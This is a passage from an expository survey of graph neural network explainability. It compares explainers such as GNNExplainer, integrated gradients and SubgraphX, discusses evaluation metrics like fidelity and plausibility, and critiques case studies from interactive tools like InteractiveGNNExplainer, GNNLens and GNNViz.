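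Disagreements over many predictions also give evidence of their cause. If most come from errors, the same few explainers should score best on every measure and mostly agree with each other. If most arise because the explainers are designed to answer different questions, the ranking should change with the measure, while explainers designed to answer the same question should agree.

Some disagreements have neither cause. In the toy graph, any two of paper T's links are sufficient for its class, so two runs of GNNExplainer could return different pairs that are both correct.

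### Measuring disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations of single predictions. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements. To judge whether explanations disagreed, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the scores were not comparable between methods.

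Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the $k$ highest-scoring features of two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|\text{top}(E_a,k)\cap\text{top}(E_b,k)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations, rank agreement only if it has the same position, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The remaining two measures cover features that the user selects, and are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

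We can apply the first four to paper T's word scores. Integrated gradients gave "neural" 1.5 and "proof" −0.75 with an all-zero baseline, and 0.5 and 0.25 with a baseline of (1, 1). GraphSVX, which scores only T's own words, gave them −0.78 and −1.17.

| Measure ($k=2$) | Zero base-point and (1, 1) base-point | Zero base-point and GraphSVX |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
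| Rank agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.5 | 0 |

All three sets of scores are correct, so low agreement is not a sign of error. High agreement can also mean little. T has only two words, so the top two always match. Krishna and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each. They compared the top five features, and any two lists of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Random lists would average 0.71.

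The stricter measures showed a lot of disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input. But these two groups disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this pattern if the methods within each group measured the same thing.

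In a separate online study, people with experience of explanation methods compared conflicting explanations for COMPAS. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. This also means people can choose whichever explanation is convenient. None of these experiments involved graphs.

### Twelve explainers on six graph datasets

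*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compares the plausibility and fidelity of twelve explainers on eight GNN designs and six synthetic datasets. Plausibility is the AUC of the explanation's scores against the planted pattern. Fidelity combines sufficiency and necessity for whole-graph predictions, but covers only sufficiency for node predictions, because removing the explanation might remove the node itself. The table shows which explainer achieved the best result with any GNN.

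| Dataset | Prediction | Highest plausibility | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Graph | RG-Explainer | SubgraphX |
| Grid-House | Graph | PGExplainer | Integrated gradients on edges |
| Stars | Graph | Integrated gradients on edges | Gradients on edges |
| House-Color | Graph | Guided backpropagation | PGExplainer |
| Shapes | Node | Grad-CAM | PGExplainer |
| Infection | Node | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |

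SubgraphX searches for subgraphs with high Shapley values, and RG-Explainer builds a subgraph step by step. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are gradient methods first developed for images. Seven of the twelve explainers came first at least once, but only Grad-CAM came first on both measures for the same dataset, and it did so only on Infection.

The results look more orderly when averaged over the GNN designs. SubgraphX did best on both measures for graph predictions, and GNNExplainer did best on both for node predictions. This somewhat supports the view that one good method is enough if the user chooses it by task. However, Longa and colleagues kept only the best-explained class in each case and then averaged ranks, so a narrow win counted as much as a wide one.

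The GNN design also affected the results. GIN, which adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, was the hardest to explain on graph predictions, but its explanations had the highest fidelity on node predictions. GCN was the easiest to explain on graph predictions. Longa and colleagues suggest this could be because most researchers develop and test their explainers on GCNs.

In one case, two explainers gave opposite answers for the same GIN. The graphs had two planted stars, each with a central node and several arms. Class activation mapping gave the centres the highest importance, while integrated gradients gave them little. Plausibility and fidelity were practically the same for both explainers, so we can't use these scores to choose between them.

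### Sufficiency against necessity

Rankings also depend on how a benchmark combines sufficiency and necessity. GraphFramEx, an evaluation framework that Amara, Ying and colleagues published in 2022, uses a characterization score, which *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) describes as a balance between the two. With equal weights, the score is

$$\text{charact}=\frac{2\,\text{Fidelity}^+\,(1-\text{Fidelity}^-)}{\text{Fidelity}^+ +(1-\text{Fidelity}^-)}$$

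This is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. Longa and colleagues use the same formula for graph predictions. An explanation with a Fidelity+ of 0.60 and a Fidelity− of 0.05 scores 0.74. In the molecule with two interchangeable NO₂ groups, an explanation that marks only one of them is correct about what is sufficient for the label. It still scores about zero, because that group is not necessary and Fidelity+ is therefore about zero.

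*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan et al., 2022), which introduced CF², avoids some of this loss of information. It defines separate probabilities of sufficiency and necessity, both taken from causal inference theory.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the distinction matters in practice. Its method, NSEG, searches for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient, and it had the highest characterization score in most tests. On one dataset, MSRC_21, GNNExplainer scored higher because its explanations had an extremely low Fidelity−. A version of NSEG optimized only for sufficiency also had a lower Fidelity− than a version optimized only for necessity. Because these two versions differ mainly in what they optimize, comparing them gives better evidence of a difference in questions than comparing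 unrelated explainers does.

### A steadier ranking in malware detection

In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) found a ranking of explainers that changed less. They trained a GCN to recognise malicious programs from graphs whose nodes are blocks of code and whose edges show which block can run next. The GCN was 94.7% accurate. They then measured its accuracy when it was given only the edges that an explainer had ranked highest. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency (plain gradients) did best, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer.

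The order stayed the same when they changed the rule for turning edge scores into a subgraph. The usual rule keeps the highest-scoring edges, which may not all be connected. Their alternative starts from the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adds the best edge that touches the subgraph so far. This nearly doubled GNNExplainer's accuracy when the subgraph kept less than 90% of the edges, which means that much of its poor result came from the selection rule rather than its scores.

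"Consistency" in this study does not mean agreement between explainers. It describes how much one explainer's fidelity varies when the graph changes slightly:

$$\Delta^+=\max_i \mathcal F^+(G_i')-\min_i \mathcal F^+(G_i')$$

Here the $G_i'$ are copies of a graph with a few nodes or edges missing, and $\mathcal F^+$ is Fidelity+. Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 copies of each graph and used those that kept the same prediction and a similar embedding. Fidelity+ generally varied little across these copies. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. *Measuring What Matters*, which covers eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations, reports generally high stability but a severe lack of pertinence, or relevance, in several widely used methods.

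### The planted pattern may not be the right answer

The malware study covers one GNN and one task, so its ranking may not hold for other models or tasks. Larger benchmarks don't settle the matter, because both common measures have serious problems.

Plausibility depends on the assumption that the GNN uses the planted pattern. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer challenged that assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). A GNN may ignore the pattern and still classify correctly, and an explainer that accurately shows what the GNN used would then get a low score.

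In the Grid dataset, for example, graphs in one class contain a planted three-by-three grid, and the benchmark counts the whole grid as the explanation. The rest of the graph contains no squares, so a GNN only has to find one square.

A GNN with two classes can also learn to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. In the Grid-House dataset, graphs in one class have both a grid and a house, and graphs in the other have only one of them. Explanations with higher plausibility also had higher fidelity for graphs with both patterns, but high plausibility went with low fidelity for graphs with only one. If the GNN assigned graphs to the one-pattern class because it did not find both patterns, no highlighted subgraph could show the reason, and every structural explainer would give a misleading answer.

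The clearest evidence comes from the Stars dataset, where the class depends on whether a graph has one, two, or at least three planted stars. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, every network predicted "three or more", even for a single star. The stars, supposedly the correct explanation, were therefore not enough to produce the right label in two of the three classes.

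BA-Shapes has a similar problem. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested which parts of a house a GCN needs to classify the house's middle nodes. The square or the triangular roof alone worked about as well as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the roof would have found a smaller sufficient subgraph but would score lower for omitting the rest of the house.

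The choice of metric can also change how accurate an explanation appears. GNNExplainer's explanations for these middle nodes had an average AUC of 0.98, but the score was 0.51 when Himmelhuber and colleagues used a version based on precision and recall. The usual AUC overstates accuracy here because most edges are irrelevant and easy to rank low.

The same study contains direct evidence of error. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave the GCN only the final explanation and checked whether the label changed. It did for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations on BA-Shapes and 18% of PGExplainer's. Both methods look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, so these explanations failed, although some of the failures may come from cutting the subgraph to a fixed size. The figure for CF-GNNExplainer was 39%, but that method looks for links whose removal changes the label, which this test does not measure.

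### Removing edges creates unfamiliar graphs

Fidelity needs no planted pattern, but it requires running the GNN on graphs with parts missing. Such graphs can look very different from the training data. The prediction may change because an important part is missing or simply because the GNN has never seen a graph like this. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a GNN's embeddings of toxic fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, even though the fragments were valid explanations.

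To see how this affects fidelity, they included three artificial explainers in a comparison. One always gives the known correct explanation, one gives random scores, and one ranks the edges in reverse of the correct order. They measured how well each explanation alone preserved the prediction. The random explainer ranked first on BA-2motifs, and the reversed explainer ranked first on a set of graphs made from handwritten digits.

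On five of the six datasets, the three best explainers also changed depending on whether researchers removed edges by deleting them or by setting their weights to zero.

Amara and colleagues propose to let the GNN adapt. They remove the share $t$ of edges that an explainer ranks highest from all the graphs, train the GNN further on what remains, and measure its test accuracy:

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{TestAcc}(t)$$

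A high score means the GNN could not make up for the loss of these edges. Gradient methods and occlusion, which measures the effect of deleting one edge at a time, had mostly beaten GNNExplainer on the ordinary measure. But after the further training, they had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene, and several were no better than random.

A score "no better than random" is weaker evidence against an explainer than it seems. On all the datasets with known explanations except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones, so the test hardly separates a perfect explainer from chance there. The further training also produces a different network from the one that made the prediction. If this network learns to use other edges, the edges that the original relied on will seem unimportant. That can easily happen, since a GNN was still 85% accurate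 on MUTAG after losing half the edges at random.

GNNExplainer ranked best on average for node predictions in the comparison of twelve explainers and among the best in *GInX-Eval*, but it ranked worst of five on malware and had the lowest precision of three in most of SCALE's tests. Rankings change with the task, the GNN design and the measure, so no explainer is best in general. But this does not prove that the explainers answer different questions, because unreliable tests would also make the rankings change.

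### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a mathematical reason to expect disagreement that does not depend on a benchmark. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates the complex model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\underset{g\in\mathcal G}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

$\mathcal G$ is the class of simple models, such as all linear ones. The input changes by a random amount $\xi$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal Z$ called the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ then differ. Eight popular methods fit this description. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features, occlusion removes one feature at a time, and integrated gradients scales all the features down together.

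The theorem needs a distance between $f$ and the simple models. It is the largest error that even the best simple model makes over all possible inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \ell(f,g,0,x)$$

If an explanation $g^*$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$, then by the theorem there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

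To prove this, let $x_{adv}$ be the input where $g^*$ differs most from $f$, and let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{adv}$. The largest error of $g^*$ on this line is then its largest error anywhere. By the definition of $d(f,\mathcal G)$, every simple model has an error of at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ somewhere, so $g^*$ has an error at least that large on the line.

Paper T, for example, has a score of $(2n-3)/(n+1)$ when $n$ of its links are in place, which gives −3, −0.5, 0.33 and 0.75 for zero to three links. A straight-line explanation that is exact at two and three links predicts −0.5 for zero links, an error of 2.5. Even the best straight line is off by 0.625 somewhere, which is the distance in the theorem. The first line is reliable for predicting what happens if T loses one link, but not if it loses all three.

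Han and colleagues also showed the effect on data about life expectancy. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Which methods did best therefore depended on how the features were altered, much as the results in *GInX-Eval* depended on how edges were removed.

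### What the theorem leaves open

If $f$ is itself a simple model, the distance is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, but explanations can still disagree. The toy network is linear in the words, yet integrated gradients gave "proof" a negative score with one base-point and a positive score with another. Han and colleagues found that, for linear models in general, SmoothGrad and plain gradients return the model's weights, while integrated gradients and occlusion return each weight multiplied by its input.

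The proof never uses the assumption that $g^*$ is accurate near $x_0$, so the result holds for good and bad explanations alike. The input $x_{adv}$ may also never occur in practice. If it is a molecule that cannot exist, for example, the large error would not matter to a chemist.

The theorem also concerns a fixed explanation rather than the method that produced it, so a user who cares about a different neighbourhood can often run the same method again there. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood, which then determines the best one. This supports asking a precise question, and a user with a single such question may need only one explanation.

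The theorem doesn't cover examples, because a similar training paper is not a function that imitates the GNN. DeepLIFT, which SCALE uses for its feature scores, and Grad-CAM aren't such functions either. So the theorem doesn't help much in deciding whether to show a subgraph, word scores and examples together, as INGREX was meant to do.

It also does not show that a combination would be more accurate. The average of two linear explanations is also linear, so the theorem applies to it too. Two separate explanations can cover two neighbourhoods, but only if the user knows which explanation applies to which neighbourhood.

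The malware study does include a combination that helped, RankFusion, which merges the edge rankings of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. If an edge has similar ranks in both, RankFusion uses the larger rank number. Otherwise, it uses the rank from the explainer with the higher measured accuracy. The merged ranking was more accurate than either original at every subgraph size, although the gain over integrated gradients was modest. Since RankFusion uses accuracy to settle large differences, a comparison based on accuracy favours it. Both explainers rank edges by importance, so the gain probably comes from correcting errors rather than from adding a different kind of information.

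### When different methods compute nearly the same thing

Some explainers that look very different are closely related. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with the edge gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an edge's weight changes. Its main results hold under the following conditions.

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
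| GNNExplainer keeps exactly the edges with a positive contribution | One linear layer that sums the neighbours' messages, two classes, no penalties on the mask |
| GNNExplainer's best mask value for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative | The gradient has the same sign at every mask value from 0 to 1, and the other edges do not change |
| Gradients and occlusion give an edge the same score in each layer | Any number of layers, all linear |
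| EiG-Search, a newer method, scores a single edge exactly as occlusion does | Any GNN, unweighted graph, removed edges get a weight of 0 |

The reason is easiest to see with one linear layer, where the output is a sum with one term for each link. Keeping the links with positive terms and dropping those with negative ones makes the predicted class as probable as possible, which is GNNExplainer's goal.

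He and colleagues tested this on graphs with 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network had to predict whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's mask with a much simpler one that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional, was 0.998.

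In a four-layer network on another task, the similarity was 0.85. This is less impressive, because masks without negative values easily get high similarity scores. If 70% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask that kept every edge would already reach 0.84.

On real data with node predictions, few edge gradients changed sign as the mask value went from 0 to 1, so the condition mostly held. With graph predictions, which the malware study and *GInX-Eval* both used, almost all did. Even where the condition holds, GNNExplainer follows only the sign of a gradient, while gradient methods use its size to rank edges. Both points may help explain why GNNExplainer and the gradient methods differed so much in the two studies.

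The toy graph meets the sign condition. The gradient for each of T's three links is positive at every mask value, so without penalties GNNExplainer would keep all three. When two runs return different pairs of links, the disagreement therefore comes from the penalties and the random start, not from anything in the network.

These results weaken the case for showing many explainers side by side. If GNNExplainer and edge gradients highlight the same edges in a simple GNN, the user has run nearly the same calculation twice, so the match is not independent support. However, the proofs mostly cover linear networks with two classes and consider one edge at a time, and edges often matter only in combination.

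### Sorting disagreements by cause

GNNExplainer and edge gradients sometimes disagree because they measure different things. In the task with red and blue nodes, suppose the network predicts "more red". GNNExplainer gives a link to a blue neighbour the value 0, the same as a link to a grey one. The edge gradient is negative for the blue neighbour and close to zero for the grey one. GNNExplainer shows which links to keep, and the gradient also shows which links counted against the prediction. Both are correct, and a user might want both. GNNExplainer alone may still be enough, because He and colleagues recovered the links to blue neighbours by running it again with the other class as its target.

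Methods used to answer the same question can also give different results because they use different reference points. T's link to A contributed 0.31 to its score according to the edge gradient, 0.42 according to deletion, and 1.25 according to integrated gradients that start from T without any links. A user who sees the three numbers without their reference points might conclude that two of the methods are broken. Once the user decides which comparison matters, they need only one of the numbers. If two methods still disagree when they use the same reference point, the disagreement has another cause.

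If an explanation fails the test for its own question, the disagreement is probably due to an error. CF-GNNExplainer would return three deletions for T, although two are enough to change its class. The explanations from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer that did not preserve the label also fail their test. A second explainer might alert the user to such an error, but the user still would not know which of the two to believe. They could find out by running the GNN on the explanation, as long as the reduced graph is not too unlike the training data.

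None of the benchmarks sorts its disagreements in this way, so nobody knows what share of them comes from error. Finding out would require GNNs whose correct explanations are known exactly. The task with red and blue nodes comes close, because its network is simple enough to work out the correct score of every link by hand.

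## Using several explanations to test a hypothesis about a model

The main practical argument for showing several explanations comes from Bui and colleagues, who claim that users can confirm hypotheses with them. However, two explanations that fit a hypothesis may fit a rival hypothesis equally well. To tell the hypotheses apart, a user has to change the graph, run the model again and check whether the prediction changes as expected.

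*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi et al., 2024) lists questions that users should be able to ask: why the model made a prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if the graph were different, how to get a different result, and which similar cases get the same result. Most explainers answer a "why" question, but testing a hypothesis requires a "what if" question. The two are easily confused. For example, Habibi and colleagues write that their virtual-reality prototype would support "what if" questions, but it only lets users select and explore nodes, not change the graph.

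### A test on the toy graph

Suppose GNNExplainer highlights paper T's links to A and B. The user suspects that the network puts T in "Neural Networks" because of the words in the neighbouring papers. A rival hypothesis is that the network puts any paper with at least two neighbours in that class, whatever the papers contain. The user can test the two hypotheses in four steps.

1. Work out what another explanation should show. If the neighbours' words matter, "neural" should have a positive score even though T does not contain it. If only the number of links matters, both words should score about zero. The actual score of 1.5 for "neural" counts against the rival hypothesis, provided that the feature scores are accurate.
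2. Choose a change on which the hypotheses disagree, and write down the expected result. Here the user keeps all three links but changes A's weights from (2, 0) to (0, 2). T should change class if the words matter and keep it if the network only counts links.
3. Run the network again. T's score falls from 0.75 to −0.25, and T moves to "Theory".
4. Make a control change, which should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. The user restores the graph and moves A's two units of "neural" to B, so that A has (0, 0) and B has (4, 0). T's score stays at 0.75. If T had changed class here too, the result of step 3 might only have shown that any change to A's text upsets the prediction.

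The links pointed to the neighbours and the feature scores to a word, which helped the user choose what to change. But the evidence came from running the network again, and it would have been just as good if the user had guessed which word to change. Several explanations are therefore mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, including rival ones that a user with only one explanation might not think of.

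### The case of node 1536

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a web tool that combines several explanations with a graph editor. It works with a GCN or a GAT on Cora, CiteSeer or a graph of Amazon products. One view shows the graph, with nodes coloured by predicted class, and another plots the embeddings in two dimensions. When the user selects a node, other panels show its features and list its neighbours with their true and predicted classes. GNNExplainer scores the links and features, and for a GAT the tool charts the attention weights.

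In the editor, users can add or remove nodes and links. The tool then reruns the network and updates every view. Users cannot yet change the features of an existing node, so they could not carry out step 3 of the toy test. A new node's features are either all zeros or copied from a template.

The main demonstration concerns node 1536, a Cora paper that belongs to "Theory" but that the GCN put in "Neural Networks". All four of its neighbours also belong to "Theory", but the GCN had put three of them in "Neural Networks" too. On the map of embeddings, node 1536 lay close to the "Neural Networks" cluster. Singh and Mukherjea hypothesised that the combined influence of the misclassified neighbours had caused the error. To test this, they removed the link between node 1536 and one of these neighbours, node 2580. The GCN then put node 1536 in "Theory", and its embedding moved visibly towards that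 cluster.

Singh and Mukherjea conclude that the user can confirm GNNExplainer's findings in this way, and that the result is evidence of errors spreading between neighbours. The experiment shows that the prediction was sensitive to this link, but it does not support either of these stronger conclusions.

GNNExplainer had scored three of the four links at 0.74 and the other at 0.73. It had not singled out the link to node 2580, so removing that link could not show that GNNExplainer's ranking was right. GNNExplainer also looks for links that preserve a prediction, not links whose removal changes it, so four nearly equal scores are of little use for predicting what will happen when one link is removed.

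The conclusion about spreading errors has a different problem. A GCN passes on vectors computed from the papers' words and does not pass on predicted classes. If node 1536 and three of its neighbours all use words common in neural-network papers, the GCN could misclassify all four without any error causing another.

Removing the link also changed how much the node's other inputs counted. Under the GCN rule, $d_i$ for node 1536 fell from 5 to 4, so in each round the weight of the node's own vector rose from 1/5 to 1/4, and the weights of its three remaining neighbours rose by about 12%. Since the GCN has two layers, the node also lost any information that had reached it through node 2580 from papers further away. If the paper's own words pointed to "Theory", removing any of the four links might have corrected the prediction.

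Singh and Mukherjea could have checked this by restoring the link and removing each of the other links in turn. The table shows what two hypotheses imply for each removal.

| Removed link | If misclassified neighbours caused the error | If losing any link is enough |
|---|---|---|
| To node 2580 | Corrected | Corrected |
| To another misclassified neighbour | Probably corrected | Corrected |
| To the correctly classified neighbour | Still wrong | Corrected |

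The hypotheses differ only on the effect of removing the correctly classified neighbour, which the case study doesn't test. It also doesn't test the combined influence of the three misclassified neighbours, which would require removing them together. The case study doesn't give the predicted probabilities either, so the change might have been from just above one half to just below it.

The case is also a weak example of using several explanations, because GNNExplainer's feature scores were not available for node 1536. Those scores might have shown whether the paper's own words pointed to "Theory". The test relied on the link scores, the neighbours' classes and the map of embeddings. Singh and Mukherjea describe their evaluation as qualitative and say that formal user studies are still needed.

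### Deleting a neighbour or silencing it

The way in which a user removes a neighbour can decide the result of a test. If we delete T's link to A, the network averages over the three papers that remain:

$$\frac{-3+2+2}{3}=0.33$$

This is above the cut-off of 0.3, so T stays in "Neural Networks". But if we silence A, by setting its contribution to zero while the network still divides by four, the result is

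$$\frac{-3+0+2+2}{4}=0.25$$

and T moves to "Theory". Both changes remove everything that A contributed. Deletion also gives the remaining papers more weight, which raises the score from 0.25 to 0.33.

A third option is to replace A's words with average ones, as GraphSVX does for absent features. With the average weights of (1.5, 0.75), A would contribute 0.75 and T's score would be 0.44.

| Change to A | T's score | T's class | Question it answers |
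|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | Neural Networks | |
| Delete the link | 0.33 | Neural Networks | Would T keep its class if it had no link to A? |
| Silence A | 0.25 | Theory | Does T keep its class without A's contribution, other things being equal? |
| Give A average words | 0.44 | Neural Networks | Does it matter that A differs from a typical paper? |

A user who asks whether A was necessary for T's class could get either answer, and neither would be a mistake. The user should choose between deletion and silencing based on the hypothesis. Deletion is the right test for a hypothesis about a citation that might not have existed, while silencing is better for one about the words in A because it doesn't change the other weights.

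In a GCN, the size of the difference depends on how many neighbours a node has. Deleting one of a node's links multiplies the weights of its other neighbours by $\sqrt{d_i/(d_i-1)}$. This increases the weights by 12% for a node with four neighbours, but by only 0.5% for a node with 99. Cora papers have about four neighbours on average, so the difference could often matter for them. In a network that adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours without dividing, the two changes have the same effect.

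An explainer and a graph editor may also remove links in different ways. If the explainer's mask weakens a message after the network has computed its weights, a mask value of zero blocks the neighbour's message, whereas the editor deletes the link before the network computes its weights. A user could then find that deleting a highly scored link has no effect and wrongly conclude that the explainer failed. In deeper networks, setting A's own words to zero also still lets words from A's other neighbours reach T through A.

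### Comparing cases without changing the graph

Two earlier tools let users test some hypotheses by comparing groups of nodes. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) helps developers find out why a GNN makes errors. Alongside the GNN, it trains one network on only the features and another on only the links. If the features-only network makes the same error as the GNN, the user may suspect the features. For each node, the tool also shows how many neighbours share its class, the most common class among the nearest training nodes, and the most common class among the training nodes with the most similar features.

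In one case study, a co-author of the tool examined a GCN that sorts 7,650 Amazon products into eight classes. The GCN misclassified 677 of them, and class 7 had the highest error rate. He first suspected that this class had too few training examples. But class 0 also had few, and the GCN classified most products in that class correctly, which led him to doubt his hypothesis.

He then compared the nearest training products. For 355 of the 369 products in class 0, most of the nearest training products belonged to the same class. This was true for only 67 of the 331 products in class 7. He concluded that training products from other classes were misleading the GCN, and suggested giving errors on class 7 more weight during training. The comparison makes this explanation plausible, but classes 0 and 7 may differ in other ways. Retraining the GCN with the new weights, or with extra class 7 examples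 in the right places, would have been a stronger test, but the case study does not include one.

Another case shows why users should also check the data. A GAT classified a paper as "Probabilistic Methods", although its label was "Neural Networks". The features-only network made the same prediction as the GAT, and most training papers with similar words were also labelled "Probabilistic Methods". The paper contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain", and its title was "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models". The user read it and decided that the label was wrong. Three neighbouring papers seemed to have the same wrong label. Feature scores and similar examples together led to a conclusion that the user could check without running the model. The same check would make sense for node 1536, whose "corrected" prediction is only known to match its label.

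CorGIE helps users find out why two nodes have similar embeddings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE*, let users compare the distance between two nodes' embeddings with the distance between their features and with a distance based on their neighbours:

$$1-\frac{|N_k(u)\cap N_k(v)|}{|N_k(u)\cup N_k(v)|}$$

$N_k(u)$ contains all nodes within $k$ links of $u$. The distance between two nodes is 0 if their neighbourhoods are identical and 1 if their neighbourhoods share no nodes.

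In a graph of films and viewers, the GNN recommended a *Lord of the Rings* film to a viewer who had watched two other films. CorGIE showed that few people had watched both the recommended film and either of those two, and the distance between the viewer and the recommended film was 0.97. For another viewer who got the same recommendation, the distance was 0.72, and the films had many viewers in common. Liu and colleagues considered only the second recommendation well supported. This comparison can show that a recommendation lacks one kind of support, but the recommendation may still have another basis.

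They also found two Cora papers with very different embeddings but a neighbourhood distance of only 0.23. The papers shared many neighbours two links away but only one direct neighbour. They conjecture that the GNN separated the papers because of their different direct neighbours. A user could test this by giving the papers more shared direct neighbours and checking whether their embeddings move closer. As a control, the user could give each paper the same number of new neighbours without any overlap. CorGIE was not designed for such changes, so the conjecture remains untested.

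### Changing the graph and running the model again

GNNViz does let users change links and see new predictions. Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, search for changes to the adjacency matrix $A$ of the form

$$A'=A+C^-\odot S^-+C^+\odot S^+$$

The matrix $C^-$ has a −1 for every existing link that could be removed, and $C^+$ has a 1 for every link that could be added. $S^-$ and $S^+$ select which of these changes to make. In Preserve mode, the tool searches for a few links that keep the prediction. In Promote mode, it searches for changes that correct a wrong prediction. In Attack mode, it searches for changes that make a correct prediction wrong.

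They tried this on 5,500 photographs. The network uses a graph in which each node is a label, such as "person" or "motorcycle", and links join labels that often occur together. The original network's mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the correct labels, was 83.0%. Promote raised this to 90.4%, adding at most five links per photograph, and Attack lowered it to 25.2%.

These results show that small changes to the graph can have large effects, but they don't explain the original errors. In one photograph of a person, a motorcycle and a handbag, the network missed the handbag. GNNViz suggested adding a link from "chair" to "handbag", and with that link the network found it. But "chair" is not among the photograph's correct labels, so the missing link probably didn't cause the error. The tool suggested the link because its search had found that it would help, so the improvement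 can't count as a test of that explanation. The corrected prediction for node 1536 raises a similar doubt, since many changes can correct a prediction that was only just wrong.

A better test comes from the same team's work on Pokec, a Slovak social network. A GCN predicted the professions of 67,796 users, with region as a sensitive attribute. Its true positive rate differed by 10.3 percentage points between two groups of regions. The explanations mostly highlighted links within each group, which suggested that these links were a source of the gap. If so, adding links between the groups should reduce it.

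| Links added | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.3% | 10.3 points |
| 500 | 71.2% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 9.3 points |
| 5,000 | 67.6% | 5.2 points |

The gap narrowed steadily as Sun and colleagues added more links. This is much more informative than a single changed prediction, because the hypothesis implied the direction of the change and the effect grew with the number of links. But accuracy also fell, and adding any 5,000 links might narrow the gap by blurring the differences between users. Adding the same number of links at random, or within the groups, would have shown whether it mattered that the links joined different groups.

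Even a well-chosen change can do more than the user intends. *GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains a whole class by looking for small patterns of three to five nodes. It trains a simple student model to reproduce the GNN's predictions from the frequencies of 29 such patterns, then removes links to test whether the pattern it finds is necessary or sufficient.

In this test on Reddit discussions, the GNN distinguished question-and-answer threads, where a few central people are linked to everyone else, from general discussions, where the links branch out. When the team removed the central pattern from question-and-answer threads, the predictions changed, but the removal also often left a branching pattern behind. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the GNN relies mainly on branching. The predictions might also have changed because the central pattern was gone, and the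 experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding branches while leaving the central pattern in place would help separate them.

On BA-2motifs, the tool suggested the hypothesis that the GNN recognises houses by the triangle in the roof and treats every other graph as a ring. Removing the triangle supports this, because it doesn't create a ring. Lu and colleagues point out that, if the hypothesis is right, a new graph containing any triangle might be classified as a house. A user could easily test this by adding a triangle to graphs with rings and, as a control, adding the same number of links without forming a triangle. The team instead repeated the explanation ten times with different sets of patterns. The tool chose the triangle five times and a triangle with one extra link the other five. This shows that the explanation is fairly stable, but the triangle was among the available patterns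 every time, and the repetitions did not test the new prediction.

GNNAnatomy covers only structure, and its GNN received no informative features. Lu and colleagues plan to show GraphLIME's feature scores beside the patterns, which would let users look for rival explanations based on features.

### What a real test requires

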